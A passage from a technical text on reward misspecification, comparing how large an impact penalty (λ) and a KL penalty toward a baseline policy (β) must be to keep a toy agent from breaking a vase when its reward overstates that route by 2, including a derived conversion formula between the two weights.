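A designer who thinks in these terms has to estimate how wrong the reward might be. In Turner and colleagues' test worlds, a side effect subtracts 2 from a performance score hidden from the agent. Suppose the reward in the room also overstates the value of the vase route by 2.

λ has to be 5 for the impact penalty to cover this error, since 5 · 0.4 = 2. The pebble route then has a penalty of 0.1, and the agent takes it for a total of 0.8. With KL alone, β has to be 2/4.6 ≈ 0.43 to cover the same error. The agent then does nothing 84% of the time, takes the pebble route 7% of the time, and still breaks the vase 9% of the time.

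The agent can choose well even if the impact penalty covers only part of the error. With λ = 0.3, the penalty covers only 0.12 on the vase route, but the agent still takes the pebble route because the vase route earns just 0.1 more. How large λ must be depends on how good the gentler alternative is. If the pebble route were blocked, the agent would break the vase unless λ exceeded 2.5. Where failures can be observed, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* shows that a designer can set such a weight from the failure rate instead of estimating the error beforehand.

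Reward error makes λ and β comparable, but it doesn't give a single exchange rate between them. For an agent certain to take a given route, the two penalties cover the same error when

β = λ · c / ln(1/π₀)

At λ = 1, this gives β ≈ 0.087 for the vase route and β ≈ 0.0043 for the pebble route. The two rates would be equal only if the baseline's log-probabilities were proportional to the impact penalties.
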